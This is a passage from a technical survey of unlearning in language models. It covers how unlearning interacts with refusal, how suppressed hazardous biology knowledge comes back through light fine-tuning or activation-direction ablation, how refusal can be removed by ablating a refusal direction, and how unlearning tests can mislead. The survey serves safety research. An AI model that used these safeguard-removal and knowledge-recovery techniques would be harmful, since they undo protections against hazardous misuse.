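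JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

P is the model's prediction for the next token, Q puts all the probability on the target token, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the model gives the target token probability q, the size of the gradient is 2(1 − q) with plain KL and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) with JSD. For a refusal that starts at q = 0.001, that is about 2 for KL and 0.007 for JSD. JensUn therefore makes smaller updates at the start, which does less damage and allows longer training.

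Singh and colleagues wrote questions about five little-known historical topics that Llama-3.2-3B had learned about in pretraining, including the Cod Wars. They asked each question in many wordings and counted a fact as forgotten only if every reply was wrong. They then trained the unlearned models further, either on unrelated data or on the retain set. The table shows the percentage of facts the models could still recall for at least one wording of the question, compared with 76% for the original model.

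| Method and training length | After unlearning | After unrelated training | After retain-set training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 400 steps | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL, 400 steps | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU, 400 steps | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The first column doesn't show whether knowledge was removed, because a model that always says "No idea" would score zero with its knowledge intact. The last two columns do provide evidence. With 200 steps, the retain set brought back 23% of the facts, which means many had only been hidden. With 400 steps, it brought back almost none.

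In another test, similar to Deeb and Roger's, retraining the JensUn model on two of the five topics raised its score on the other three to 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. The model could not have learned those facts from the retraining data, so some knowledge had survived, but far less was recovered than the 88% in Deeb and Roger's 2024 test. On one topic, retraining on up to 10 of the 20 questions recovered at most one of the remaining answers.

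Training towards a refusal target does not necessarily change the stored fact, but long training may damage it or make it very hard to reach. The loss and the length of training seem to matter more than the target's wording, since "Don't know that" worked as well as "No idea". Simple refusal training was far less effective. On a benchmark about famous people, where Singh and colleagues used a different small model, it lowered recall from 91.0% to 89.1% on fill-in-the-blank questions and from 78.6% to 74.8% on direct questions, while JensUn lowered recall to 16.3% and 6.1%. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and how well this works in larger ones is unknown.

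Training a model to refuse some questions can also spoil its answers to others. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, tested three versions of "I don't know" training on TOFU. When the forget set covered 5% of TOFU's authors, two versions scored zero for general usefulness. That score is a harmonic mean, which is zero if any component is zero, so those two models may still have kept some abilities. The third version scored 75.2, close to the original model's 75.9, but it did worse than the other two on forgetting (60.9 against 70.2). The researchers think fixed targets such as "I don't know" often have only superficial effects, because the effects do not carry over from questions to other kinds of text.

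Other groups have tried to change the parts of a model that retraining would otherwise restore. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) directs unlearning at the minor components of the activations, which are the directions that account for little of their variation. Adding this to RMU and to another method reduced recovery on WMDP and on Deeb and Roger's dataset of years, with little loss of performance on MMLU. According to *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), robustness depends on which weights move, not on how far they move overall.

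Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model so that small changes to its weights do not undo what it has learned, looked promising but has given mixed results. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) added it to RMU and a second unlearning method, then retrained the models on paragraphs about each removed concept that left out the answers to the test questions. Accuracy after retraining was within about one point of the accuracy without it. The paper explains that both methods edit only a small part of the network, which limits what the technique can affect.

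*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains the model against probes, so that a classifier can no longer read the forgotten material from its activations. This addresses a weakness that Łucki and colleagues found in refusal training. However, a model trained with RMU had already passed a similar test, and it recovered the knowledge after retraining on ten examples. The paper also reports better results than earlier methods on retraining, and these are therefore stronger evidence of removal than its probe results.

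## What happens to refusal when knowledge is removed

If a model still refuses harmful requests after unlearning has removed the relevant knowledge, that would complete the double dissociation between refusal and knowledge. Showing this requires measuring how often the unlearned model refuses such requests, because knowledge benchmarks such as WMDP do not measure refusal.

### Six unlearned copies of one model

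A small study from August 2026 measured knowledge and refusal in six existing copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other groups had made the copies by unlearning WMDP's biology material, each with a different method. One used RMU, one used NPO and one used gradient difference. Two combined RMU or NPO with ILU, a technique meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The last used IDK-AP, which trains the model to say "I don't know" about the removed material and adds a loss term to protect its answers to other questions. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions and refused 98% of requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

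The researcher wanted to know whether unlearning leaves knowledge in the model but makes the model refuse to reveal it. If so, removing the refusal direction should bring the knowledge back. This test is valid only if the direction controls refusal in the unlearned copy, so the researcher first checked that removing it stopped the model from refusing new harmful requests. As controls, the researcher also removed random directions and a direction built the same way as the refusal direction.

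| Copy | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILU-RMU | 34.3 | 65.3 | 98%, falling to 0% without the refusal direction |
| RMU | 28.0 | 62.5 | lower than in the original, and only partly removable |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 | 47.3 | 0% before any edit |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 24.9 | fell after the edit, but the text was too degraded to interpret |
| NPO | 26.6 | 54.6 | too incoherent to measure |
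| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 54.7 | too incoherent to measure |

Only ILU-RMU gave a clean result. It had lost 38.9 points on WMDP but refused as often as the original model. Removing the refusal direction ended its refusals but recovered no knowledge. The 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points, and the control directions had no effect either.

The other copies show that unlearning often changes refusal too. The most striking case is IDK-AP, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" but left it complying with most harmful requests. One possible reason is that the loss term protecting other answers discourages the model from declining questions outside the forget set, which may discourage safety refusals as well.

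### What one clean case can support

ILU-RMU completes the double dissociation because it refuses harmful requests despite having lost most of its knowledge score. An ordinary chat model without its refusal direction shows the opposite pattern, answering harmful requests while keeping its score. If both abilities depended on a single resource, these two results could not both occur. Removing the refusal direction hardly changed the choice of letter in an intact Llama-3.1-8B or the score of ILU-RMU, a damaged copy of Llama-3-8B. This meets Sternberg's condition that the lack of effect should hold in both intact and damaged models.

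There are three reasons for caution. Refusal was at 98% both before and after unlearning, so a ceiling effect could hide some weakening. The knowledge test was a forced choice, which mostly bypasses refusal, so a model that was only declining to answer should not have scored as low as 34%. The failure to recover knowledge mainly shows that the refusal direction was not interfering with the choice of letter, and there was little reason to expect such interference because RMU works by disrupting activations on hazardous text.

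The most important reason is that much of the knowledge was still there. The researcher tried two other ways of recovering it. The first came from *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, in which Arditi and Chughtai noticed that activations in an RMU model suddenly grow at layer 8 because of the noise RMU adds, and tried to remove the direction of that noise. The researcher found such a direction by averaging the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set prompts, and then removed it. The second was to fine-tune each copy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that contains no biology. All figures are percentages, except the last column, which is in percentage points.

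| Copy | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP without the forget-set direction | WMDP after arithmetic training | MMLU change after arithmetic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 | 69.5 | −3.3 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3 | 57.9 | 57.8 | −5.9 |
| NPO | 26.6 | 56.4 | 49.3 | −1.8 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 | 42.1 | 40.4 | −6.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | no confirmed gain | 54.1 | +29.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | no confirmed gain | 44.3 | +2.4 |

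Both methods recovered about 60% of what ILU-RMU had lost. Neither could have taught the model hazardous biology, so the unlearning had suppressed that knowledge without removing it. The gradient-difference result is weaker evidence, because that copy scored at chance on MMLU before the arithmetic training and seems to have regained general ability. IDK-AP recovered least, but its MMLU score of 47.3% suggests that it had also lost the most general ability of the copies that still wrote readable text.

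Even the recovered scores overstate how much usable knowledge came back. The researcher removed the forget-set direction from the RMU and ILU-RMU copies, had them write out their reasoning, and compared the questions they newly answered correctly with those they had answered correctly all along.

| Copy and type of answer | Sound reasoning (%) | Right letter without support (%) | Contradictory or incoherent (%) |
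|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, recovered | 40 | 23 | 37 |
| RMU, correct all along | 63 | 0 | 37 |
| ILU-RMU, recovered | 47 | 10 | 43 |
| ILU-RMU, correct all along | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers had sound reasoning behind them. Much of the incoherence comes from the unlearning itself, since incoherent reasoning also appears behind answers that were correct throughout, whereas the original model contradicted itself about 7% of the time. The samples were small, probably about 30 answers each judging by the percentages, which would make each figure uncertain by 15 to 20 points either way. If 47% is about right, roughly 11 of the 24 points that ILU-RMU regained reflect knowledge backed by sound reasoning, which is still far more than the refusal edit could have recovered.

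ILU-RMU is therefore good evidence that refusal and RMU's disruption, two ways of blocking an answer, can work separately in the same model. It is weaker evidence that refusal and stored knowledge are separate, because the copy mostly lost access to knowledge it still had.

### Choosing what happens to refusal during unlearning

*Beyond Forgetting* shows that a developer can lower a model's knowledge score while pushing refusal in either direction. Its methods resemble RMU, but they train activations on the forget set towards a target that depends on a chosen direction v:

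addition: h₀ + c v

removal: h₀ − c (h₀ · v) v

h₀ is the original model's activation, v has length one, and c sets the strength. The researchers used a refusal direction for v, then repeated the training with a random direction. They tested the models on harmless requests after addition and on harmful requests after removal. The WMDP scores cover biology and cybersecurity, and all figures are percentages, shown before and after unlearning.

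| Model | Training target | Requests | Refused | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | add refusal | harmless | 3.8 → 100.0 | 58.7 → 31.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | add random | harmless | 3.8 → 4.8 | 58.7 → 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | remove refusal | harmful | 98.1 → 1.9 | 58.7 → 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | remove random | harmful | 98.1 → 98.1 | 58.7 → 57.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | add refusal | harmless | 8.6 → 37.5 | 54.4 → 26.7 |
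| Zephyr-7B | add random | harmless | 8.6 → 9.6 | 54.4 → 26.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | remove refusal | harmful | 90.3 → 49.0 | 54.4 → 36.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | remove random | harmful | 90.3 → 82.7 | 54.4 → 52.1 |

A model with a low knowledge score can evidently refuse everything or almost nothing. Adding a random direction lowered the WMDP score about as much as adding the refusal direction, so the loss of knowledge did not depend on the increase in refusal. This doesn't show that a model with the random direction added still refuses harmful requests, because the researchers tested it only on harmless ones.

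Training Llama-3-8B to remove the refusal direction lowered its WMDP score by 20 points, although ablating a refusal direction in a running model usually has little effect on knowledge scores. The removal strength c may explain part of the difference, since c = 1 removes exactly the activation's component along the refusal direction, while larger values reverse its sign. The training also lowered MMLU from 63.8% to 55.1%, so some of the WMDP loss was probably due to general damage to the model. According to the paper, both methods may mask the knowledge without erasing it.

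Llama also began to refuse harmless everyday instructions, although the forget set was text about biology and cybersecurity. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which contains no requests or refusals, so the retain loss did not directly protect how the model responded to users. Other unlearning methods that use plain text as the retain set also lack direct protection for refusal.

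### Unlearning that damages refusal by accident

The order of training can tie refusal to knowledge that a developer later wants to remove. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, Sweeney (2026) taught small models 64 made-up secrets, each a random string paired with a project name. Sweeney then trained the models to refuse requests about those projects, and finally tried to remove the secrets.

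The ideal result is a model that had the same safety training but never learned the secrets. Sweeney trained such a model for comparison and measured each model's refusal margin, m = log p(refusal) − log p(compliance). The score for an edit is

closure = (m after the edit − m before it) / (m of the comparison model − m before the edit)

A closure of 1 means that the edited model matches the comparison model, 0 means that the edit left the margin unchanged, and a negative value means that refusal became weaker. Gradient-ascent unlearning made the secrets harder to extract, but its closure averaged −43.4 over five trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, even though the training included a term for safety. On average, the edit moved the margin in the wrong direction by about 43 times the gap it was meant to close. NPO weakened refusal much less, with an average closure of −1.33. RMU left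 refusal nearly unchanged, but at the settings Sweeney tried, it also left the secrets nearly unchanged, so the result provides little evidence about whether one can change without the other.

Sweeney's explanation concerns the shape of the safety loss, which measures how badly a model does at the refusals it has learned. If an unlearning step of size α moves the weights in direction d, the loss changes by approximately

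α (g · d) + (α²/2) dᵀH d

where g is the gradient of the safety loss and H is its matrix of second derivatives. Successful safety training ends near a minimum, where g is close to zero, so the second term dominates. If the loss curves upwards along d, the step makes refusal worse. This gives a reason for unlearning to harm refusal even if the two have separate mechanisms, because both live in the same weights and a large enough step in almost any direction can disturb something. It predicts the direction of the damage but not its size.

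In this setting, a developer can suppress a secret and preserve much of the refusal that later training built around it. The simplest way to remove a secret is to subtract the weight change from learning it. Sweeney also subtracted an estimate of how the later safety training had altered that change. In all 60 trials across three small models, this gave stronger refusal than simple subtraction, with average gains in closure of 0.33 to 0.44. After either edit, a test for distinguishing the true secret from decoys did only slightly better than chance.

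These figures may exaggerate the danger to ordinary safety refusals. Sweeney deliberately trained refusal on the same names as the secrets, and closure can be very large when the gap in its denominator is small. Closure also doesn't measure how many requests the model would stop refusing.

When an unlearned model answers a hazardous question, it has not necessarily lost its ability to refuse, because the original model may have answered too. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) put the WMDP biology questions to Qwen2.5-14B without the answer options. The original model refused 0.5% of them, a copy unlearned with RMU refused 0.4%, and one unlearned with NPO refused none. The unlearned copies mostly gave wrong answers, 91.2% of the time with RMU and 97.5% with NPO. At least one of three AI judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of the RMU copy's replies and 16.9% of the NPO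 copy's, compared with 3.5% for a copy trained to refuse. Confabulation is therefore a poor substitute for refusal, even when a score based on correct answers does not distinguish between them.

### Models that never learned the material

In all of these experiments, the knowledge may still be in the weights. A cleaner method is to keep it out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining text and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on what was left.

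Their filter first searched for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from the WMDP forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the full version, a small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed all the documents with two or more terms. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered models trained on some text twice to reach that total.

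Models can score well on multiple-choice questions by guessing, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on WMDP biology. They therefore used 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. On these, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and a filtered one 33.9%. Their MMLU scores were 45.7% and 44.7%. After correction for guessing, the filtered model had about half the knowledge of the unfiltered one. In a harder test that scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

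The filtered model seems to have scored low because it lacked the facts, rather than because it was unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. The filter might have removed examples of such questions, but when the researchers gave both models more than 98,000 documents of multiple-choice practice, each gained only about two points.

The retraining results are stronger evidence that the facts were absent. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that alters an already trained model's activations on hazardous text. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on hazardous text, the models resisted recovery for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. In an experiment by Łucki and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten harmless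 examples restored most of an RMU model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is still not much for a determined attacker, and that a filtered model can use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

These models cannot show what happens to refusal, because O'Brien and colleagues did not separately instruction-tune them or train them to refuse. The direct test would be to train filtered and unfiltered models to refuse requests about hazardous biology, then compare how reliably they refuse those requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. No one seems to have published this comparison. Several companies both filter pretraining data and train their models to refuse, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they evaluated the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model that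 had both filtering and refusal training. Its developers filtered out sexual content and personal data, and still plan to add filters for other individual harms.

### Teaching refusal to a model that lacks the subject

The closest experiment uses medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on text with the medical content filtered out. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine. Rathi and Radford then trained them to chat, and after that to refuse health questions while answering other requests.

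The study compared three ways of filtering medical training data. Document filtering drops any document that a classifier marks as medical. Token removal keeps the document but replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens visible but doesn't train the model to predict them.

| Training data | Refusal of new health questions | Refusal of other requests |
|---|---|---|
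| Token removal | about twice the unfiltered model's rate | no notable increase |
| Loss masking | slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | no notable increase |
| Document filtering | only slightly above its rate on other requests | high |

The model with token removal had very little medical knowledge, but it learned to refuse medical questions better than a model trained on medical text. Learning to refuse questions about a subject evidently does not require knowledge of the answers.

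Rathi and Radford think that the model learned to distinguish words it had trained on from words it had not. A health question contains many unfamiliar tokens, so it is easy to recognise. This is closer to the familiarity signal behind some epistemic abstention than to a judgement that a request is harmful. It would also explain why the advantage disappeared with loss masking, where the model still saw the medical words in context. A linear probe on the filtered models could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as one on the unfiltered model. It did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a filtered model may have trouble refusing questions about one part of a missing subject while answering questions about another.

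Unfamiliarity is a less useful cue for recognising real hazards. A request for help with a dangerous pathogen may use the same words as a question about vaccines, and if a filter keeps the vaccine material, those words will still be familiar to the model. The experiment also used ordinary health questions, which are harmless, so it could not test whether a model can recognise harm it has never read about.

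### Whether refusing harm requires knowing about it

A model might need some knowledge of harmful behaviour to recognise a harmful request, even if it does not need to know the answer. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested this by varying the amount of unsafe text in the pretraining data of 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web text for safety and compared a model trained on the raw mixture with one trained on only the safest category. Other models were also trained on rewritten unsafe material, with explanations of the risks, examples of refusals, and moral lessons.

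All the models then received the same kind of safety training. Maini and colleagues compared the data mixtures only after further fine-tuning the models on GSM8K, because fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal. The first two rows below are alternatives, and each later row adds to the one before it.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after arithmetic training (%) |
|---|---|
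| Raw mixture | 38.8 |
| Safest text only | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6 |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0 |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. The five-point difference is weak support for this, because the safest text also covers fewer facts and the model may have been worse in general. The later training mixtures produced larger gains, but they include direct practice at refusing and explanations of why things are wrong, so they don't isolate the effect of knowing about harm. None of the models was wholly ignorant of harm either, because the safety training included harmful requests.

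The comparison also leaves open whether ignorance affects how a model learns to refuse or only how long its refusal lasts. The model with the full set of safety measures and the one trained on raw text both complied with almost no harmful requests before the arithmetic training. They differed only after that training disturbed what they had learned.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested two of these models, a standard one and one trained on filtered data, on whether they could be made to comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning for compliance, and it was much easier to sway with a prompt containing examples of compliance. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for *propensities*, such as being toxic or willing to help with harm, which need no special knowledge. On this view,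 a developer could remove hazardous biology without weakening refusal, provided the training data still includes enough about harmful behaviour for the model to recognise it. This explanation fits both sets of results, but the evidence on propensities comes from small models, and the evidence on facts comes from models not trained to refuse.

Lee and colleagues argue that knowing even the hazardous answers helps a model refuse the right questions. They trained Qwen2.5-14B to refuse hazardous biology questions, but also to answer the same questions when a special marker came before the answer. In normal use the marker is absent, so the model refuses. On open-ended questions, this version refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions and 30.1% of ordinary virology questions. A version with the same refusal training but no practice at answering refused 94.7% and 48.2%. Practice at answering therefore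 made refusal more selective, though the model also refused slightly fewer hazardous questions.

To test whether knowledge was the cause, they varied the share of correct answers in the practice material from 30% to 100% and measured

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on ordinary questions) / (refusal rate on hazardous questions)

Across 24 runs, models that answered more hazardous questions correctly with the marker present also refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation was 0.68 when the models wrote longer answers instead of single letters.

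This is the best direct evidence that knowing the answers helps a model refuse well, because the researchers set the share of correct answers. But every run started from a model that already knew much of the material, scoring 79.2% on WMDP biology. The runs with few correct answers also trained the model to give wrong ones, which could have made refusal less precise simply by making the training noisier. The version that was not trained to answer started with the same knowledge but refused less selectively, so knowledge alone was not enough to produce the benefit.

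## How to test whether a model has unlearned something

Unlearning can change what a model knows, how readily it refuses, or both, so no single score can show whether it worked. A developer has to measure knowledge in a way that refusal affects as little as possible, and measure refusal separately on questions about the removed subject, other harmful requests and harmless questions.

Refusal and knowledge need separate measures, such as a refusal rate for the first and a forced-choice score for the second. A low forced-choice score can mean that the knowledge is gone or only suppressed, that the model has become incoherent, or that it has learned to avoid the right option.

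Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, illustrate the problem with incoherence. They tested two copies of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions, one unlearned with RMU and one with ELM. Both scored about 30%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The researchers scored any reply that did not begin with one of the four answer letters as a guess, at 25%. Only 40% of the RMU copy's replies began with a letter, and about 40% of those were right, which gives 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 25 = 31%. The ELM copy gave a letter 90% of the time and was still right only about 30% of the time.

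The two copies therefore reached the same score in different ways. The RMU copy's 40% may overestimate its knowledge, because it may have given proper answers mostly to the questions that RMU disturbed least. Scoring the most probable of the four letters, regardless of what the model would have written, avoids the formatting problem. Jang and colleagues found that this score closely matched the one based on replies, so formatting was probably not hiding much knowledge.

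A model can also have a low average score but still do well on some topics. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) describes a copy of Llama-3-8B that scored 16.8% after unlearning cybersecurity material but remained proficient in some areas of cybersecurity.

### Why a score below chance is a warning

A model with no information about the right answer should rank it first, second, third or fourth equally often, so its accuracy on four-option questions should be about 25%. If its accuracy a is reliably lower, its ranking depends on which answer is right. Anyone can exploit that by discarding the model's first choice and guessing among the other three:

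accuracy after discarding = (1 − a)/3

This gives 25% if a is 25%, 30% if a is 10%, and 33.3% if a is zero. If training has made the model rank the right answer last every time, the model scores zero on the benchmark, but its outputs still identify every answer, because picking its last choice gives 100%.

Some questions have wrong options that attract people who don't know the answer, such as popular misconceptions. A model that never learned the material may choose them too, so its score is the best baseline for testing whether another model has unlearned it.

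Chance also affects scores more on small tests. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) treats material as forgotten if accuracy stays below about 35%. Its smallest group has about 184 questions, on which guessing has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so 35% is roughly three standard deviations above the 25% expected by chance. That limit is lenient, since a model that knew 13% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 35%. With no lower limit, a model that scored 5% would also pass, although that score on 184 questions would be strong evidence that it was avoiding the right answers.

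### Defining unlearning by uncertainty

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, define unlearning by how uncertain the model becomes. They measure uncertainty with entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over the possible answers y. Entropy is zero if the model assigns all the probability to one answer and highest if it assigns every answer the same probability. A model has unlearned a fact if its entropy is close to that of a model trained without the fact. Obfuscation adds false or irrelevant associations, which move probability from the true answer to a few distractors, so the entropy stays below that of a model trained without the fact. The original association also remains, so the model may still give the true answer when a question rules out the distractors.

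The researchers tested this on facts about real people that Llama-3.1-8B already knew. For obfuscation they used WHP+, which trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name substituted. Their own method, DF-MCQ, generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person and trains the model to give every option the same probability:

loss = KL(model's choice ‖ equal probabilities) on the target's questions + KL(model's choice ‖ original model's choice) on questions about other people

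This loss does not use the correct answers. The researchers then asked open questions, five-option questions, and yes-or-no questions about whether a particular answer was right.

| Measure | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions refused (%) | 0.0 | 9.2 | 92.7 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (%, guessing gives 20) | 74.3 | 36.7 | 18.9 |
| Entropy over the five options (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
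| Says "yes" to the right answer (%) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.6 |
| Says "yes" to wrong answers not used in WHP+ training (%) | 47.7 | 100.0 | 65.5 |

The WHP+ model accepted every answer, right or wrong, so its "yes" answers don't show whether it had kept the facts. Its multiple-choice score is much better evidence that it had kept some of them. The DF-MCQ model accepted right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. This could be due to leftover knowledge or to chance, since only 23 questions tested right answers.

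DF-MCQ produces refusals even though its loss contains no examples of refusing. This fits the idea that some models decline by default when a name is unfamiliar. However, Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person, so the 92.7% refusal rate partly reflects that choice.

The main weakness is that the multiple-choice test measures what DF-MCQ trained the model to do. A change near the output could make the answer letters about equally likely while leaving the facts in place. The researchers argue that removing the knowledge is the easiest way for the model to lower the loss, but they report no retraining test that could check this.

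Equal probabilities also represent ignorance poorly. A model that had never read about the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi could still guess from his name that he was more likely to have been born in Florence than in New York. The target, by the researchers' own definition, should be that model's uncertainty, which may be below the maximum. They accept that the boundary between obfuscation and unlearning isn't clear, since adding enough distractors could eventually amount to removal.

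### Honest ignorance and two revealing controls

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* covers refusal as well as knowledge. It proposes the goal of honest ignorance, meaning that a model has lost the information and says so. There are three conditions:

- In a forced choice, the model's ranking of the options gives no usable clue to the answer. The right option should be neither consistently first nor consistently last.
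- In open questions, the model declines to answer about the forgotten material but still answers other questions.
- Its performance on everything else stays about the same.

The method has a separate training signal for each of its three goals. The first lowers the probability of only the answer's tokens, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". The second teaches refusal. The model writes replies and learns to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy that has been told it has no information about the person. The researchers remove the answer's tokens from those probabilities, because the copy might otherwise complete an answer that the model had begun. The third signal preserves the model's answers to other questions.

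The study's two controls, which both keep the original Qwen3-VL-8B's weights, are especially useful for judging tests. One is instructed to reply "I don't know", and the other has a refusal direction added to its activations. The 120 multiple-choice questions are about invented people the original model learned about in training. All figures are percentages, and the last column includes the correction for guessing.

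| Version | Ordinary accuracy | Exact refusals | Forced-choice accuracy | Forced choice, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7 | 0.0 | 64.2 | 52.2 |
| Instructed to refuse | 0.0 | 100.0 | 43.3 | 24.4 |
| Steered to refuse | 0.0 | 92.5 | 45.8 | 27.8 |
| Trained to forget and refuse | 5.0 | 70.0 | 15.8 | −12.2 |

On an ordinary test, both controls would appear to have forgotten everything. Forced choice shows that they had not, but it recovers only about half of the original model's corrected score. Refusal alone can therefore lower a forced-choice score by about 20 points with no loss of knowledge. Forced choice mostly bypassed refusal in the WMDP experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, but only partly here. A developer should measure how much a refusal instruction lowers the original model's score before treating a drop of this size as evidence that knowledge was removed.

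The trained model's 15.8% is below chance, so it needs the same scrutiny. The model got 19 questions right, and guessing would produce a score that low only about 1% of the time. But when the researchers put every option in each of the four positions, accuracy was 27.7%, so the order of the options explains much of the shortfall. They also tried always picking the option the model ranked first, second, third or fourth. The best of these rules reached 30.0%, which luck could easily explain. The model's ranking therefore seems to contain little usable information about the answers.

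Other results in the study weaken the case that the knowledge was removed. On a test with reworded questions and altered pictures of the same people, the trained model scored 40.0%, compared with 60.8% for the original. Its accuracy was 3.9% when only the questions were reworded, so the altered pictures probably brought the answers back. Forgetting carried over to the altered test much better in the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, where accuracy fell from 49.2% to 7.5%.

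The effects of the two forgetting signals were also less independent than the design suggests. Forced-choice accuracy was 64.2% in the original model, 50.0% after training without the signal that suppresses the answer, and 58.3% after training without the refusal signal. Only training with both signals brought it down to 15.8%. If suppressing the answer had removed the knowledge by itself, leaving out the refusal signal should have made little difference. The attempts to recover the answers changed only the prompts, so they don't show how the model would respond to retraining.

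### Refusing when the model has no preferred answer

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, connect forgetting and refusal more directly. They train a model to have no strong preference among possible words when it answers a forgotten question, and then use that lack of preference to trigger a refusal. They measure it with a quantity from physics called free energy:

E = −T log Σ exp(z/T)

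z is the model's score for a token before conversion to a probability, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and T is a constant. A few very high scores give a low energy, while uniformly low scores give a high one. Training pushes the energy above one limit on the forget set and keeps it below another on the retain set. During use, a separate rule averages the highest energies in each reply and replaces the reply with a refusal if the average exceeds a threshold.

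In Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 25.7% on WMDP's biology questions and from 39.2% to 27.4% on its cybersecurity questions. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.5% to 52.6%. On TOFU, the rule caught every question about the forgotten authors, even when the prompts were written to evade it. Yang and colleagues also report that the forgetting on TOFU largely persisted after retraining.

Free energy is not a reliable measure of uncertainty, however. Adding the same number to every token's score changes the energy but not the probabilities. With a four-token vocabulary and T = 1, scores of (5, 1, 1, 1) and (−5, −9, −9, −9) both give the first token a probability of about 95%, but the energies are −5.05 and 4.95. Training could therefore raise the energy of a question the model is meant to forget and leave the answer just as likely. The fall in WMDP accuracy suggests that training did more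 than this, but high energy alone can't show that a model has forgotten something.

The refusal rule also runs outside the model's weights. A company can enforce it on its own service, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the rule.

### Whether "I don't know" survives a second question

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that an unlearned model should acknowledge that it can't answer and keep to that when asked again. They tested nine unlearning methods with WMDP's biology material. The table gives the percentage of open questions that some of the models refused at first, and the percentage they refused both at first and after a mild follow-up.

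| Model | Refused at first | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 |

RMU and BLUR are unlearning methods that disrupt activations. The researchers designed ReVa, which moves activations on hazardous text towards a direction computed from the model's own refusals. When applied after RMU, ReVa and another kind of refusal training produced almost the same initial refusal rate, but ReVa's refusals were much more stable. A single round of questions would not have revealed this difference.

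Gu and colleagues also gave the models an "I don't know" option in multiple-choice questions. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO chose it very often when it was the last option. When the researchers replaced it with a sentence about liking the weather in California, the models chose that almost as often. With the options in random order, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected by chance. The NPO model that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested often chose an apology for not knowing, and a preference for the last position could explain much of that too.

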